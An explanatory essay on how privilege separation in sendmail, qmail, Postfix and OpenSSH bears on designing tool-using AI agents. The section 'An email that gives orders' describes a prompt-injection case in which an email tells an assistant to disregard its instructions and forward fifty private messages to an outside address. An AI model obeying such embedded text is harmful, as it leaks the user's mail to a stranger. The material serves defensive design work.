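# What Privilege-Separated Mail Servers Teach About Giving AI Agents Tools

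## What is privilege separation, and why compare mail servers with AI agents?

Privilege separation is a way of building software in parts that have different permissions, so that the part which handles input from strangers cannot do anything dangerous. Programmers began to build internet mail servers this way in the late 1990s, after years of break-ins through sendmail, then the internet's main mail server. AI agents raise a similar problem, because the same language model that reads web pages and messages anyone may have written can also send mail, delete files or spend money. Whether privilege separation suits AI agents depends on the details of how both mail servers and agents work.

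### The path of a message

A mail server is a program that accepts email and passes it on to another machine or to a user on the same machine. Its technical name is "message transfer agent", though "agent" here has nothing to do with AI. *Email Architecture* (Crocker, 2009), a reference description of internet mail, distinguishes this transfer service from the programs people use to read and write messages.

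Suppose Alice writes to Bob at another company. Her mail program hands the message to her company's mail server. That server looks up which machine accepts mail for Bob's company, connects to it and sends the message by the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), a short exchange of text commands that name the sender and the recipient and then announce the message. Bob's server writes the message to a queue on disk before it confirms receipt, because confirming makes it responsible for the message. A later step takes the message from the queue and delivers it, usually to Bob's mailbox. IBM Research's *Postfix, past present and future* (2010), a set of slides on one of sendmail's successors, shows that the server may instead write the message to a named file, forward it to another machine, or pass it to a program that runs on each message as it arrives.

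Any machine on the internet can connect to Bob's server, and a stranger chooses all the text it sends, from the commands to the last line of the message. Postfix's developers wrote in an early security overview that mail software needs great care for this reason, even when it has no special rights and never communicates with the network directly. An odd address that the receiving code stored harmlessly in the queue can still make the delivery code malfunction an hour later.

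### Processes, accounts and root

These mail servers run on Unix, where a running program is called a process and each process runs under a user account. The account determines which files the process may open. An administrator can create an account for a single service, rather than a person, and give it almost no permissions. The kernel, the core of the operating system, prevents processes from accessing each other's memory.

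The root account may do anything on the machine, including reading and changing every file, controlling every process and taking on the identity of any other user. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) points out that the kernel distinguishes mainly between root and everyone else. A program that needs one of root's powers has therefore usually received all of them.

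There are good reasons to run a mail server as root. Traditionally, only root may listen on port 25, the network port where mail arrives, and running as root is the simplest way to write to mailboxes that belong to many different people. But it also makes programming errors more dangerous. A common error in C is the buffer overflow, in which code copies input into a reserved block of memory without checking the input's length. If the programmer reserves room for 256 characters of an address and an attacker sends 2,000, the excess overwrites neighbouring memory, which may hold the location of the next instruction. By choosing the excess carefully, the attacker can make the processor run code they supplied. That code has all the rights of the process it runs in, so if the process runs as root, the attacker controls the whole machine, as happened with many of sendmail's bugs.

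### Least privilege

The principle of least privilege, which should have prevented this, is older than sendmail. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder listed it in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* as one of eight principles for designing computer protection. Under it, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". An accident or error then does less damage, and anyone investigating the misuse of a right has fewer programs to examine. Saltzer and Schroeder likened the rule to the military's "need to know". They also admitted that nobody knew how to build a flawless system, and they offered the principles as warnings that a design deserves a second look if it violates one.

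Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles, "separation of privilege," is easily confused with privilege separation. Their principle is that a sensitive act should require two keys held by different people, as with a safe-deposit box at a bank. Privilege separation now means dividing one program into parts with different rights.

Least privilege by itself protects a mail server only partly. If the job needs root, then the smallest set of rights for the job includes root, and whoever takes over the program gets root. But most of the job, including parsing addresses, doesn't need root.

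### How a program gives up its own rights

Provos and colleagues worked out privilege separation in detail for OpenSSH, a program for logging in to a distant machine. Its server has the same problem as a mail server. It has to talk to whoever connects before it knows who they are, and it needs root to check passwords, prove its own identity with a secret key and start a session for the user. In the older version, one process did all of this as root for as long as the connection lasted.

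In the divided version, a root process called the monitor creates a child process for each connection, and the child gives up its privileges before it handles anything from the network. It first confines itself to an empty directory in which it cannot create files, then changes to a user account that nothing else uses. The child can then only compute, exchange data with whoever connected, and send requests to the monitor over a private channel. It does all the decoding of network data.

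For anything that requires root, the child sends the monitor a request from a fixed list of numbered types. The monitor checks the request, does the work and returns the result. The services are deliberately narrow. For example, proving the server's identity requires signing a value with the secret key. The child sends the value to the monitor, which keeps the key and returns only the signature. For a password login, the child cannot open the password database, so it sends the name and password to the monitor, which returns only whether they are correct.

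The monitor also tracks the login's progress. At the start, the child may request encryption parameters and one signature. It may then check a user name, and only after that try to authenticate. The monitor terminates if it receives an invalid request. It also determines whether the login has succeeded. Once it has, the first child exits and a new one starts with the logged-in user's rights.

A stranger who exploits an overflow in the code that unpacks network data controls the child completely and can send any request that the monitor permits at that stage. Provos and colleagues concede that the child can also open connections to other machines on the local network or try to exhaust the computer's resources. But it cannot read the key or become root without a second bug, in the monitor or in the kernel.

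The monitor had 900 lines of code. Together with the authentication and cryptographic code that also needs root, it made up about a third of some 26,000 lines, including libraries. From this Provos and colleagues estimated that two thirds of future bugs would no longer give an attacker extra rights, which holds only if bugs are spread evenly through the code. Actual bugs are better evidence, though the sample is small. They examined five serious holes in OpenSSH and its libraries, each of which could give an attacker root, and found that privilege separation would have contained all five. Some of these were unknown when they built the system, so they could not have designed it around those. Separating the code meant changing only about 2 per cent of the existing lines and adding some 3,000 new ones, and it slowed logins by only a few thousandths of a second. OpenSSH's documentation now describes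 privilege separation as mandatory.

Mail servers used privilege separation before OpenSSH did. *Privsep and privdrop*, isopenbsdsecu.re's short history of the technique, dates its use in qmail to 1997, in Postfix to about the same time, and in OpenSSH to 2002. Provos and colleagues acknowledged that Postfix was related to their design, but noted that a login service needs close cooperation between its privileged and unprivileged parts, while the parts of a mail system need much less.

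### What an agent is

On its own, a language model can only take in text and write text. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) explains that making it act requires a program that sends the model its input, reads the reply, carries out any actions requested in it, returns the results, and repeats this until the work is done. This program is the harness, and an agent is a language model working in such a loop.

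The harness gives the model a list of tools, such as "read message" or "send message". A tool call is the part of the model's reply that names a tool and gives details such as the recipient and the text. Joshi describes the reply as "a request, not a decision". The harness can run the call, refuse it, or ask a person first.

The model usually retains nothing between replies, so on each round the harness resends the developer's instructions, the user's request, the earlier replies and the tool results. All of this has to fit into the context window, the largest amount of text the model can process at once. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, traces the security problem to this shared space, which holds text from the user alongside text from strangers. Labels mark where each piece begins and ends, but nothing isolates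 the pieces from each other as a kernel isolates two processes.

### An email that gives orders

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize the morning's mail. The model replies with a tool call to fetch the new messages. The harness has the mailbox login, and the model has no direct access to the mailbox, which *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025) notes is generally true of email agents. So the harness fetches the messages and adds their text to the context. One message, from a stranger, has a paragraph about an invoice followed by a sentence telling the assistant to disregard its instructions and forward the last fifty messages to an outside address. *Prevent prompt injection in email agents*, a guide from the email software vendor Nylas, uses nearly the same example. If the model treats that sentence as an instruction, its next reply contains a tool call to forward the mail. The harness runs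 the call and sends fifty private messages to the outside address under the user's name.

This is prompt injection: text from an outsider that makes a model follow the outsider's instructions. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, put the mechanism in one line of notation. Let *p* be the prompt that describes the task and *d* the data to work on. The model, *F*, then computes

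*F*(*p* ‖ *d*)

where ‖ means joining two texts end to end. The model receives a single text, and an order inside *d* looks like an order inside *p*. Developers can train a model to tell them apart, and this helps, but Jacob and colleagues point to attackers who study such a defence and find a way round it. They also draw a boundary that is easy to miss. A message that merely lies, about the amount of an invoice for instance, can do harm too, but it leaves the model's task as it was, and they do not count it as prompt injection.

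In the example, the harness ran as its programmer intended, and nothing overflowed. The older term for this kind of failure is "confused deputy", in which a party with less authority tricks a program into misusing its greater authority. The programmer Simon Willison applied the term to email assistants in 2023.

### The question both designs have to answer

Sendmail could read a stranger's message and use root privileges in the same process. Similarly, the model in the simple assistant above both reads strangers' messages and chooses what to do with the user's mailbox. The software around the model often adds to the risk. According to *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026), agent frameworks typically run all their agents and tools in one process, so an attacker who hijacks one agent gains the authority of the whole system.

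So a designer must decide which part may read, which part may act, and what may pass between them. In OpenSSH, the child reads, the monitor acts, and a short list of numbered requests passes between them. Some agent designs use two models, a reader that sees untrusted text but has no dangerous tools and an actor that has the tools but never sees the raw text. What the reader passes to the actor is the handoff. Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) state an aim for *L3M*, a harness built at Amazon, that would also fit OpenSSH: injected text may change what the model requests but must not change what the model is allowed to do.

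The main difficulty for agents seems to be passing information safely between the separated parts. In OpenSSH, the monitor receives a number and a few fields, which fixed code can check. An assistant acting on an email needs some of the email's meaning, and free text that conveys that meaning can also carry an attack. In this respect, an agent is more like OpenSSH, whose parts constantly exchange information, than like a mail server.

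Agent researchers know where privilege separation comes from. Jacob and colleagues credit Provos and colleagues with introducing it, although qmail had applied it five years before OpenSSH did, and *Twin Agent* (2026) cites the Provos paper among its architectural defences. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, argue for least privilege and other established rules. Fokou (2026), in *Parallax*, comes closest to discussing the mail servers, in one sentence that lists Postfix among the programs built on privilege separation. None of these papers compares the mail servers' designs and bug records at length with the software around an agent. The bug records are the main reason to make that comparison, because qmail and Postfix have been exposed to the open internet since the late 1990s, while the defences for agents are a few years old at most.

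## Why did one bug in sendmail often give away the whole machine?

Sendmail did nearly all of a mail server's work in one large program that ran as root. Most of the work didn't need root, but an attacker who took over any part of the program usually got root.

### One program, started in two ways

On a typical machine in the 1990s, a background sendmail process, or daemon, listened on port 25 for mail from other machines, while local users and programs ran sendmail as a command to send messages. Administrators normally installed it "set-user-ID root", a Unix setting that makes a program run as root no matter who starts it. A student with an ordinary account on a university machine could therefore start a root process and choose its input. The blogger fanf, in a 2006 post on mail server design, adds that such a program inherits settings and open files from the process that started it, which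 causes particularly subtle problems.

The process that received a message then did most of the remaining work. It parsed the addresses, looked up mailing lists, read the recipients' forwarding instructions and connected to other mail servers. Bernstein (2007), who wrote the rival server qmail, says in *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0* that sendmail tried to deliver each message as soon as it had accepted it, unless the processor was busy. O'Reilly's *Why root?*, part of a sendmail handbook, explains that sendmail normally called a separate program to deliver to local mailboxes, contrary to the popular belief that it ran as root in order to write to them. Some of those delivery programs ran as root too.

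Bernstein, who was promoting qmail as a competitor to sendmail, wrote in qmail's documentation in December 1995 that "any minor bug in 41000 lines of code is a major security risk". Many minor bugs, such as a wrong date in a log, give an attacker nothing. But if a bug let an attacker run code, it mattered little where in sendmail the bug was. By Bernstein's count, sendmail also grew by 30 per cent, from 178,375 words of code in March 1996 to 232,188 in May 1998.

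### Why sendmail needed root

O'Reilly argues that running sendmail as root was mostly necessary to give users what they wanted. They wanted sendmail to listen on the standard mail port, which only root may open. They wanted to redirect their mail with a .forward file in their home directory, even if they had closed that directory to everyone else. Some kept mailing lists in files that only they and sendmail could read. A .forward file can also name a program to run on each message, for example to sort it, and users wanted that program to run with their own rights. For everything except the port, sendmail used root's power to become another user.

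Running sendmail under an ordinary account caused new problems. If an administrator chose the account "nobody", sendmail could no longer switch to Bob's account, so it would run the program in Bob's .forward file as "nobody", along with every other user's. The "nobody" account would also own the mail queue, so, as O'Reilly points out, any user could break into the queue and modify it.

But sendmail needed root only at certain moments. It needed root once at startup, to open port 25. Pomeranz notes that other servers, such as the Apache web server, open their port as root and then give up root before handling outside requests. Sendmail needed to become Bob only when it read Bob's instructions or ran Bob's program.

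### Repeating the kernel's checks

Because sendmail ran as root, it also needed its own code to check whether a user was allowed to read a file. Suppose Bob makes his .forward a symbolic link, a file that points to another file, and its target is a colleague's private notes. The kernel would stop a process with Bob's rights from opening the notes, but it lets root open almost any file.

According to Bernstein, sendmail copied the delivery instructions out of the file and recorded which user was responsible for them, sometimes in a queue file for later use, so that it could run Bob's program under Bob's account. This took a considerable amount of code, which had "quite a few bugs". When Bernstein was a new Unix user, his .forward ran a program that created a file each time. He looked through thousands of these files and found that sendmail had occasionally run the program under somebody else's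 account. He objected that the operating system already has code to check file permissions and keep track of users. In qmail, the delivery program runs under Bob's account from the start, so the kernel does the checking.

The *older open source release notes* from Proofpoint, which now maintains sendmail, list more and more of these checks. In June 1997, version 8.8.6 began to reject .forward files that were links if anyone but the owner could write to the directory. In September 2001, version 8.12.0 added checks for forwarding files that a group or everyone could write to, along with options to turn the checks off. Nine months later, version 8.12.4 permitted some links again if the administrator had set two particular options.

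Bernstein's objection applies less well to the 1997 rule than to the basic questions of whether Bob may read a file and whose program sendmail is about to run. The rule was meant for an attacker who can write to Bob's home directory and plants a .forward there that points to a file only Bob may read. A process running as Bob has permission to open that file, so the kernel's check wouldn't stop the attack.

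### The 2003 flaw in the header parser

On 3 March 2003, Internet Security Systems announced a hole in sendmail that its researcher Mark Dowd had found. The company's *Remote Sendmail Header Processing Vulnerability* (2003) warned that a remote attacker could gain root on any vulnerable server. The bug was in the code that extracts addresses from a message's header, the lines such as "From:" and "To:" above the text. An address there may have a comment beside it in parentheses, such as a person's name, which sendmail has to separate from the address. A specially made header could overflow the memory reserved for this work. Version 8.12.8 fixes the bug by dropping comments that are too long.

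An attacker needed only to send an email. The daemon passed the email's header to the address-extraction code, where the overflow let the attacker's code run inside the daemon with all its rights. CERT/CC's *Remote Buffer Overflow in Sendmail* (2003), a warning from the coordination centre for computer security at Carnegie Mellon University, describes these rights as "typically root".

The address-extraction code has to take a header and return an address. It never has to open a mailbox, start a program or become another user. It could do these things only because it shared a process with code that needed to. Bernstein later used this code as an example of work that a program could do with almost no rights.

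Because the attack was in the message itself, a mail server without the bug would pass it along like any other mail. CERT/CC warned that an attacker could take over a sendmail machine deep inside a company's network even if the server at the edge ran different software, and that many firewalls would let the message through. A successful attack left nothing in the log of an unpatched server. When CERT/CC published the warning, it knew of a working attack only in a laboratory, but it expected a public one.

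CERT/CC advised administrators who could not patch sendmail immediately to turn on the RunAsUser option, which makes the program run under a less privileged account. The bug would remain, but an attacker who exploited it would get only that account's privileges.

### From the 1988 worm to 2006

Sendmail's bad reputation went back to 1988, when the Morris worm, the first major attack on the internet, exploited a debugging feature that many sites had left on. *Sendmail: Theory and Practice* explains that an attacker could get the daemon to accept a Unix command where it expected an address. This required no buffer overflow. O'Reilly's *Maintain Security with sendmail* describes the flaw as one of the worm's ways into thousands of machines.

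Bernstein counted fourteen sendmail security holes announced in 1996 and 1997, then stopped counting. He was a rival and doesn't list the holes beside his total, but warnings from those years show the same pattern. In September 1996, CERT/CC's *Sendmail Vulnerabilities* (1996) reported two holes in all versions up to 8.7.5, one of which let any user with an account on the machine become root. That November, CERT/CC reported another hole with the same result in versions 8.7 to 8.8.2 and urged everyone to move to 8.8.3. Two months later AUSCERT, the Australian response team, reported a worse hole in 8.8.3 itself, which exposed administrators who had promptly followed the November advice. AUSCERT's *sendmail MIME conversion Buffer Overrun Vulnerability* (1997) warned that strangers might be able to run commands as root from another machine, without an account.

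Two more emergencies followed the header flaw in 2003. On 29 March, CERT/CC's *CERT Advisory CA-2003-12 Buffer Overflow in Sendmail* (2003) announced another overflow, this time in address parsing. According to sendmail's release notes, even answers from the domain name system, which sendmail uses to find other servers, might trigger it. In September CERT/CC announced another hole in the address-parsing code, which could again give an attacker the daemon's rights, "typically root". The researcher Michal Zalewski found both. In March 2006 version 8.13.6 fixed an error, also found by Dowd, in how sendmail interrupted operations that took too long. The error could have let a remote attacker run code. Writing the next year, Bernstein named 8.13.6 as the latest emergency release he could find.

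### What counts in sendmail's favour

Sendmail was designed before the internet grew large. In *Sendmail*, its author, Allman, recalls that in 1981 the network was an academic experiment with a few hundred hosts, and nobody could be sure it would become anything more. By January 2011 it had over 800 million hosts. In *The Security Architecture of qmail*, Hafiz, Johnson and Afandi clearly prefer qmail's design, but they say that nobody considered sendmail's design a problem when Allman created it, and that its security problems were no worse than those of many other widely used systems. In *Evolution of the MTA architecture*, Hafiz and Johnson (2008) describe sendmail as one of several designs that had been adequate until security became more important.

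Some of the risky code was there for a good reason. Allman wanted to connect networks whose mail formats barely agreed. He says in *Eric Allman Speaks* that sendmail therefore tried to accept, clean up and deliver even badly formed messages instead of rejecting them. This helped make it successful, but repairing bad input takes more parsing code than refusing it, and all of that code ran as root.

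Sendmail's popularity also made it an obvious place for researchers and criminals to look for valuable bugs. Internet Security Systems cited estimates that it handled between 50 and 75 per cent of all internet email in 2003, and the number of announced holes may partly reflect the extra searching. O'Reilly also credits sendmail's developers with fixing holes very rapidly. For the header flaw, CERT/CC notified the FreeBSD project seven weeks before the public announcement, and by then corrections for versions 8.9 to 8.12 were ready. Bernstein replies to this sort of defence that a slower rate of new holes doesn't help administrators who have already had a break-in.

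Like sendmail, the later mail server Exim was a large program that ran as root and did everything. In 2006 fanf judged that Exim had been "lucky owing to conscientiousness rather than to good architecture". If that is right, careful programming could keep the number of holes down for years even in a design like sendmail's. But the design affects how much an attacker gains from a hole that the programmers missed.

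### How sendmail changed

In *Sendmail Evolution*, Shapiro and Allman say that friendly competition from Exim and Postfix was influencing their work on sendmail by the end of the 1990s.

Sendmail had a RunAsUser option by 1997. Pomeranz explains that it works much like OpenSSH's later division, with the main daemon staying root and an unprivileged child handling each connection. But a process without root cannot switch to Bob's account. Xinuos' *sendmail administration* warns that with the option set, sendmail treats delivery to programs or files named in a .forward as unsafe and refuses it by default. Pomeranz therefore recommends the option for relays, machines that only pass mail on to other servers. Relays are often the machines most exposed to the internet, so the option helps where the danger is greatest, but it did not suit a university server with thousands of mailboxes.

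Sendmail 8.12, released in September 2001, changed the default installation. According to Proofpoint's security guide, only one of sendmail's reasons for needing root, putting mail from local users into the queue, calls for a command with special rights. Even that command doesn't need root, so it now runs with the rights of a dedicated group that can write to one separate queue. It passes messages to the daemon over SMTP, as another machine would, according to FreeBSD's documentation. The new default was a good defence against holes like those of 1996, which let people with local accounts become root. It also introduced a small hole, because sendmail could try to give up its group rights and still keep them. Version 8.12.1 added a check for this three weeks later.

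But root still started the daemon, which contained the header parser. Eighteen months after the split, the header flaw typically gave a stranger root on version 8.12, as it did on older versions. The two later holes of 2003 did the same. The developers had separated local submission, but the code that read mail from the internet kept its old privileges. The 2006 critique *sendmail – the MTA for insecure systems* concedes only that a second process without root "alleviates the problem".

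The developers also designed a thorough replacement, sendmail X. Sendmail's 2005 architecture document divides the program into communicating modules and gives root only to those that need it. An SMTP server deals with the outside world, a queue manager decides when to deliver each message, and delivery agents deliver it. Only the SMTP servers may write message contents to the store, which the delivery agents read, and only the queue manager controls the records of senders and recipients. The plan is much closer to qmail and Postfix than to the old sendmail, though it still had many open questions. The developers were still maintaining sendmail 8 in January 2024, when Sendmail (2024) announced version 8.18.1.

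## How did qmail and Postfix divide the work?

In both servers, a program with few rights receives a stranger's message, the message goes into a queue on disk, and other programs deliver it. The designs differ in how strictly they separate the programs and how long each program runs. Bernstein released qmail 1.0 in February 1997. Wietse Venema wrote Postfix at IBM, and by December 1998 people were publicly arguing about its security.

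### A message through qmail

Suppose a stranger's machine connects to Bob's qmail server with a message for Bob. Bernstein left listening for network connections to inetd, a general Unix tool that starts a program for each one. Here, inetd starts qmail-smtpd under an account named qmaild. This program reads the stranger's commands as ordinary input and prints its replies as ordinary output, so it needs neither networking code nor root.

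To store the message, qmail-smtpd starts another program, qmail-queue, and passes it the addresses and the text. Like the old sendmail command, qmail-queue is set-user-ID, but it runs with the rights of an account named qmailq instead of root. Mitchell's Stanford lecture slides, *Designing and Writing Secure Application Code*, show that qmail-queue splits the message into three files, one of them for the contents, and then signals the queue manager, qmail-send.

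This signal makes a strict division practical. Sendmail checked its queue only at intervals, typically every fifteen minutes to an hour, so it tried to deliver new mail immediately. qmail-send starts work as soon as a message enters the queue, so the program that receives mail from strangers never has to deliver it.

Bob has an account on this machine, so qmail-send passes a delivery request to qmail-lspawn, which runs as root and starts qmail-local under Bob's account. qmail-local reads Bob's instructions from his .qmail file, qmail's version of .forward, and writes to his mailbox or runs the program he chose. If the message were for someone elsewhere, qmail-send would contact qmail-rspawn, which starts qmail-remote to pass the message to another server. According to Packt's *the overall structure of qmail*, the delivery programs have no permission to read or change the queue on disk.

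| qmail program | Account | What it reads | What it may write | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| qmail-smtpd | qmaild | The stranger's commands and message | Replies, and input for qmail-queue | The administrator's list of local domains |
| qmail-queue | qmailq | A message from whoever starts it | New messages in the queue | Nothing about the caller |
| qmail-send | qmails | The queue | Queue records and delivery requests | Delivery reports, to decide whether to retry |
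| qmail-lspawn | root | Requests from qmail-send | No files | The machine's own records of its users |
| qmail-local | The recipient | The message and the recipient's .qmail | Whatever the recipient may write | The recipient's instructions |
| qmail-rspawn, qmail-remote | qmailr | Requests and outgoing messages | Network connections and delivery reports | The other server's replies |

*The qmail security guarantee* claims that an intruder who controlled all of qmail-smtpd, qmail-send, qmail-rspawn and qmail-remote couldn't take over the machine. The intruder could have a forged message delivered to Bob, but couldn't use the delivery request to make qmail-local write to a particular file or run a particular program. This is because of the first of Bernstein's seven design rules: "Programs and files are not addresses." Sendmail treated them as addresses, so it had to track which user was responsible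 for each one. In qmail, only Bob's own .qmail file can name a file or program, and qmail-local follows that instruction with only Bob's rights.

The intruder could still do a lot of harm to the mail itself, and Bernstein later doubted how much the division had achieved.

### A message through Postfix

In Postfix, a process named master runs as root for as long as the mail system is on and starts all the other daemons. When the stranger connects, a daemon named smtpd handles the conversation. It starts with root's rights so that it can open files such as the server's private encryption key. Before it handles any requests, it permanently gives up those rights and switches to an account named postfix.

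Postfix's *OVERVIEW.html* traces the message from there. The smtpd daemon does basic checks and passes the sender, recipients and content to another daemon, cleanup. Cleanup adds any missing headers and uses a third daemon to put the addresses into a standard form. It then writes everything to a single file in the incoming queue and notifies the queue manager, qmgr. The queue manager opens only a limited number of messages at a time, so that a flood of mail cannot use up its memory, and it has a separate queue for mail it could not deliver. For Bob's message it contacts the delivery program local, and for a recipient elsewhere it contacts smtp, which finds the other domain's servers and tries them in turn.

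| Postfix program | Account | What it reads | What it normally writes | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| master | root | Configuration files | Nothing in the path of a message | Files that only root may change |
| smtpd | postfix | The stranger's commands and message | Replies, and input for cleanup | The administrator's settings |
| cleanup | postfix | Addresses and content from smtpd | A file in the incoming queue | Its own checks and address tables |
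| qmgr | postfix | The queue | Queue files and delivery requests | Delivery reports, to decide whether to retry |
| smtp | postfix | A queue file | Network connections and delivery reports | The other server's replies |
| local | postfix, but able to become any user | A queue file, the alias lists and the recipient's .forward | The recipient's files, and marks in the queue file | The alias lists and .forward |

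The daemons communicate through channels in a protected directory, but Venema's early description of the architecture says that they treat information from these channels and from queue files as "gossip". Postfix therefore has no way to specify a sensitive destination, such as a file or a command, in a queue file. The local program has to look up that destination itself, in the alias lists or in Bob's .forward. An attacker who controls smtpd and forges a queue file faces much the same limit as an attacker in qmail-send.

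### Short-lived programs or long-lived ones

Venema borrowed from qmail's design. According to IBM Research's slides, Postfix's parallel deliveries came from qmail, but its separation of receiving from delivering came from an earlier program, smap, which was part of a firewall made by TIS. Smap had few rights, worked in a restricted directory, and left what Venema called an "air gap" between the process that received mail and the one that delivered it.

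qmail starts a new program for each step and discards it afterwards. An early overview contrasted Postfix with this "rigid hierarchy", which Venema agreed gave better insulation than sendmail's single program, but with the overhead of starting processes and passing data between them. Postfix instead reuses its daemons, an idea that came from the Apache web server. By default, a daemon exits after it has served 100 connections or waited 100 seconds for a new one, according to *LOCAL(8)*, the manual page for Postfix's local delivery program.

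Reusing a daemon process weakens the separation between messages, because if one message corrupts the process's memory, the damage can affect later messages it handles. In qmail, each connection gets a fresh qmail-smtpd process and each local delivery gets a fresh qmail-local process, though qmail-send runs continuously.

Postfix also has weaker separation between its own parts than qmail does. De Boyne Pollard (2004), in *Review of Postfix*, objects that most of the daemons share one account, so an attacker who controls one can attack the rest. The review is hostile and wrongly describes the network daemon as running as root, but it is right about the shared account. That account, postfix, also owns nearly all the queue files, so an attacker who controls smtpd may be able to read and alter other people's queued mail. Qmail gives separate accounts to its network front end, its queue manager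 and its outgoing delivery programs, and Bernstein designed each of these groups to withstand attacks from the others. Postfix's divisions do more to protect the rest of the machine from the mail system than to protect the system's parts from each other.

Venema expected some of his defences to fail. He estimated that before Postfix he had averaged one bug per thousand lines of code. At that rate, the first release, with about 30,000 lines, would have contained about thirty bugs. He argued that if security depended on a single mechanism, one error would be enough to compromise the whole mail system, so Postfix has several layers of defence. Daemons run with low privileges, many of them can be locked into a restricted directory as OpenSSH's child process is, and the network has no direct path to the local delivery program. To keep faults from escalating, the daemons limit how many objects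 they keep in memory, and the system pauses before it restarts a failed program.

Not every Postfix installation uses every layer. According to the *MASTER(5)* manual page, the restricted directory was on by default before version 3.0 and has been off by default since. Venema had called it "a considerable hurdle", but not a guarantee.

Bernstein's last rule, by contrast, was "Write bug-free code". He thought the standard C library encouraged mistakes, so he largely replaced it with his own routines, which made overflows easier to avoid. He also wrote less code. Mitchell counts about 16,000 lines in 288 files for qmail 1.01, and about 53,000 lines in 53 files for sendmail 8.8.8.

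### Why qmail's parts avoid parsing

Another of Bernstein's rules was "Don't parse." Parsing means turning loosely structured text, such as a typed command or the "To:" line of an email, into data that a program can use. Bernstein calls the reverse quoting. A program that sends data to a parser has to write it as text that the parser will turn back into exactly the same data. If there is a bug in either the quoting or the parsing, the parser can produce different data, which can create a security hole when an attacker chooses the original data.

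Bernstein's examples include an old hole in the Linux login program. The program had an option, -f, that skipped the password check for a user whom another program had already checked. A remote user could give "-froot" as a user name. The network service passed this on as a name, but login read it as the option followed by "root" and let the remote user in as root without a password. The attack worked because login treated data from the network service as an instruction, and it required no memory overflow.

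He also mentions a common way of deleting unwanted files, in which one command prints a list of file names and another splits the list and deletes each file. Because Unix allows spaces and line breaks in names, a user can choose a name that the second command will split in the wrong place, making it delete something else.

Qmail's internal files avoid this problem by having almost no syntax. Each line begins with a one-character command and ends with a zero byte, a character code that ordinary text doesn't use. For example, a recipient is written as the letter T, the address and a zero byte. The reading program treats everything between the T and the zero byte as the address, so spaces, quotation marks and parentheses need no special treatment. The programs' own interfaces also take no options, so an address that begins with a hyphen cannot be mistaken for one.

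The format matters most when the programs on either side have different rights. An attacker who has taken over the less privileged program controls every byte it sends to the more privileged one. If the second program needs a complicated parser to read those bytes, a bug in the parser may give the attacker that program's rights too, and separating the two will have achieved little. Code that only searches for the next zero byte has far fewer places for such a bug.

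Qmail parses email headers in qmail-inject, which prepares mail from local users and runs without special rights. Bernstein made a quoting mistake in this program. Before version 0.74, it put the user's account name into the "From:" line without checking for unusual characters such as parentheses. The mistake was in the same general area as sendmail's 2003 header flaw, but qmail-inject had no root privileges for an attacker to gain.

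The blogger fanf doubts that a simple format helps much in the .qmail file, because qmail reads that file with the rights of the user who wrote it. That seems right, since a user who confuses a program that has only his own rights gains no new ones.

Postfix parses more than qmail does, since its cleanup daemon also works on the headers of mail from the network. But its daemons pass little to each other, often only the name of a queue file with a list of recipients or a status. When Postfix runs a user's program on a message, it must pass on some text the sender chose, such as the sender's address. It replaces characters that may have a special meaning to the Unix command interpreter with underscores. Venema wrote that "Filtering is the best we can do," though he considered it second best to keeping network data away from the interpreter altogether.

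### Why one part must be able to become any user

Like sendmail, qmail and Postfix have to deliver each user's mail with that user's rights. Mail can arrive for any user at any time, so some part of each system has to be able to switch to any user's account, which normally requires root.

In 2025 Venema built a version of Postfix that never has root, which shows what happens without such a part. He originally built it for testing, and the following year he made it suitable for limited production use. Postfix's *UNPRIVILEGED README* forbids using it in production on machines that deliver to local users. The program in Bob's .forward would run under the postfix account, so Bob could take control of the mail system. The same account would own every mailbox, so a user who could read one mailbox file could read, change and delete all of them. Sendmail had a similar problem when administrators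 ran it as "nobody".

Removing root also weakens the separation inside Postfix. Normally a daemon opens the secret key as root and then gives up root, so an attacker who later hijacks the daemon can't open the key file. If the daemon never had root, the postfix account must be able to read the key, so anyone who hijacks a daemon can read it too. The rootless version is acceptable only on machines that pass all their mail to other servers, and the Postfix documentation describes even that use as somewhat less secure than the normal arrangement.

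Both designers kept the power to become any user in their systems but tried to limit the code that had it. In qmail, only qmail-start, which starts the system, and qmail-lspawn run as root. The process that runs qmail-local gives up root permanently before it reads Bob's instructions. The kernel then makes the permission checks that sendmail repeated in its own code.

Four Postfix daemons, including local, keep the ability to return to root. They run as the postfix user most of the time and temporarily become the user whose mail they are delivering. Postfix's manual calls this a "dual personality" and describes local as security sensitive because it needs access to both the private queue and users' files.

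The local program is also large. It has to work out where an alias leads before it can switch to the right user, and it supports many kinds of database for looking up aliases. In 2006 fanf called it one of the largest parts of Postfix and asked whether readers were happy to run all of it as root. It runs without root privileges most of the time, but an attacker who can run code inside the process can switch back to root. Venema dealt with this partly by leaving features out. For example, he disallowed one kind of pattern substitution in local's alias tables because it would have opened a security hole.

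One could shrink the delivery program by having an unprivileged part do the complicated work and send it only the result. But fanf points out that if the delivery program carried out every request unchecked, a hijacked router could send a request to append a "message" to the system's password file, and so become root. In fanf's proposed design, the delivery program receives a simple request that names a message, a file and a user. It switches to that user, checks the file against a separate list of permitted places, and writes the message. The list doesn't depend on the part that made the request, so a bug in that part cannot extend it.

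### The dispute over Postfix's submission directory

People with accounts on the machine also need to send mail. Bob must be able to add a message to the queue without having access to Alice's messages. Qmail solved this with qmail-queue, a program that any user can run and that has permission to write to the queue.

Venema wanted to avoid set-user-ID programs, and called set-user-ID "the biggest mistake made in UNIX history". He also disliked set-group-ID, a weaker version that lends a program the rights of a group. In *Postfix design directions*, Venema (1998) explained that whoever starts such a program controls its open files, settings, timers and much else. He added that even a program that is secure today can become vulnerable when Unix changes, as had happened when Unix systems introduced shared libraries. Bernstein gave the same dangers as his reason for having just one set-user-ID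 program in qmail.

Postfix used a directory instead of a helper. The directory was named maildrop, and every local user could write to it. A command with no special rights put the message there, and a Postfix daemon collected it. The directory had Unix's "sticky" setting, which stops users from deleting or renaming each other's files.

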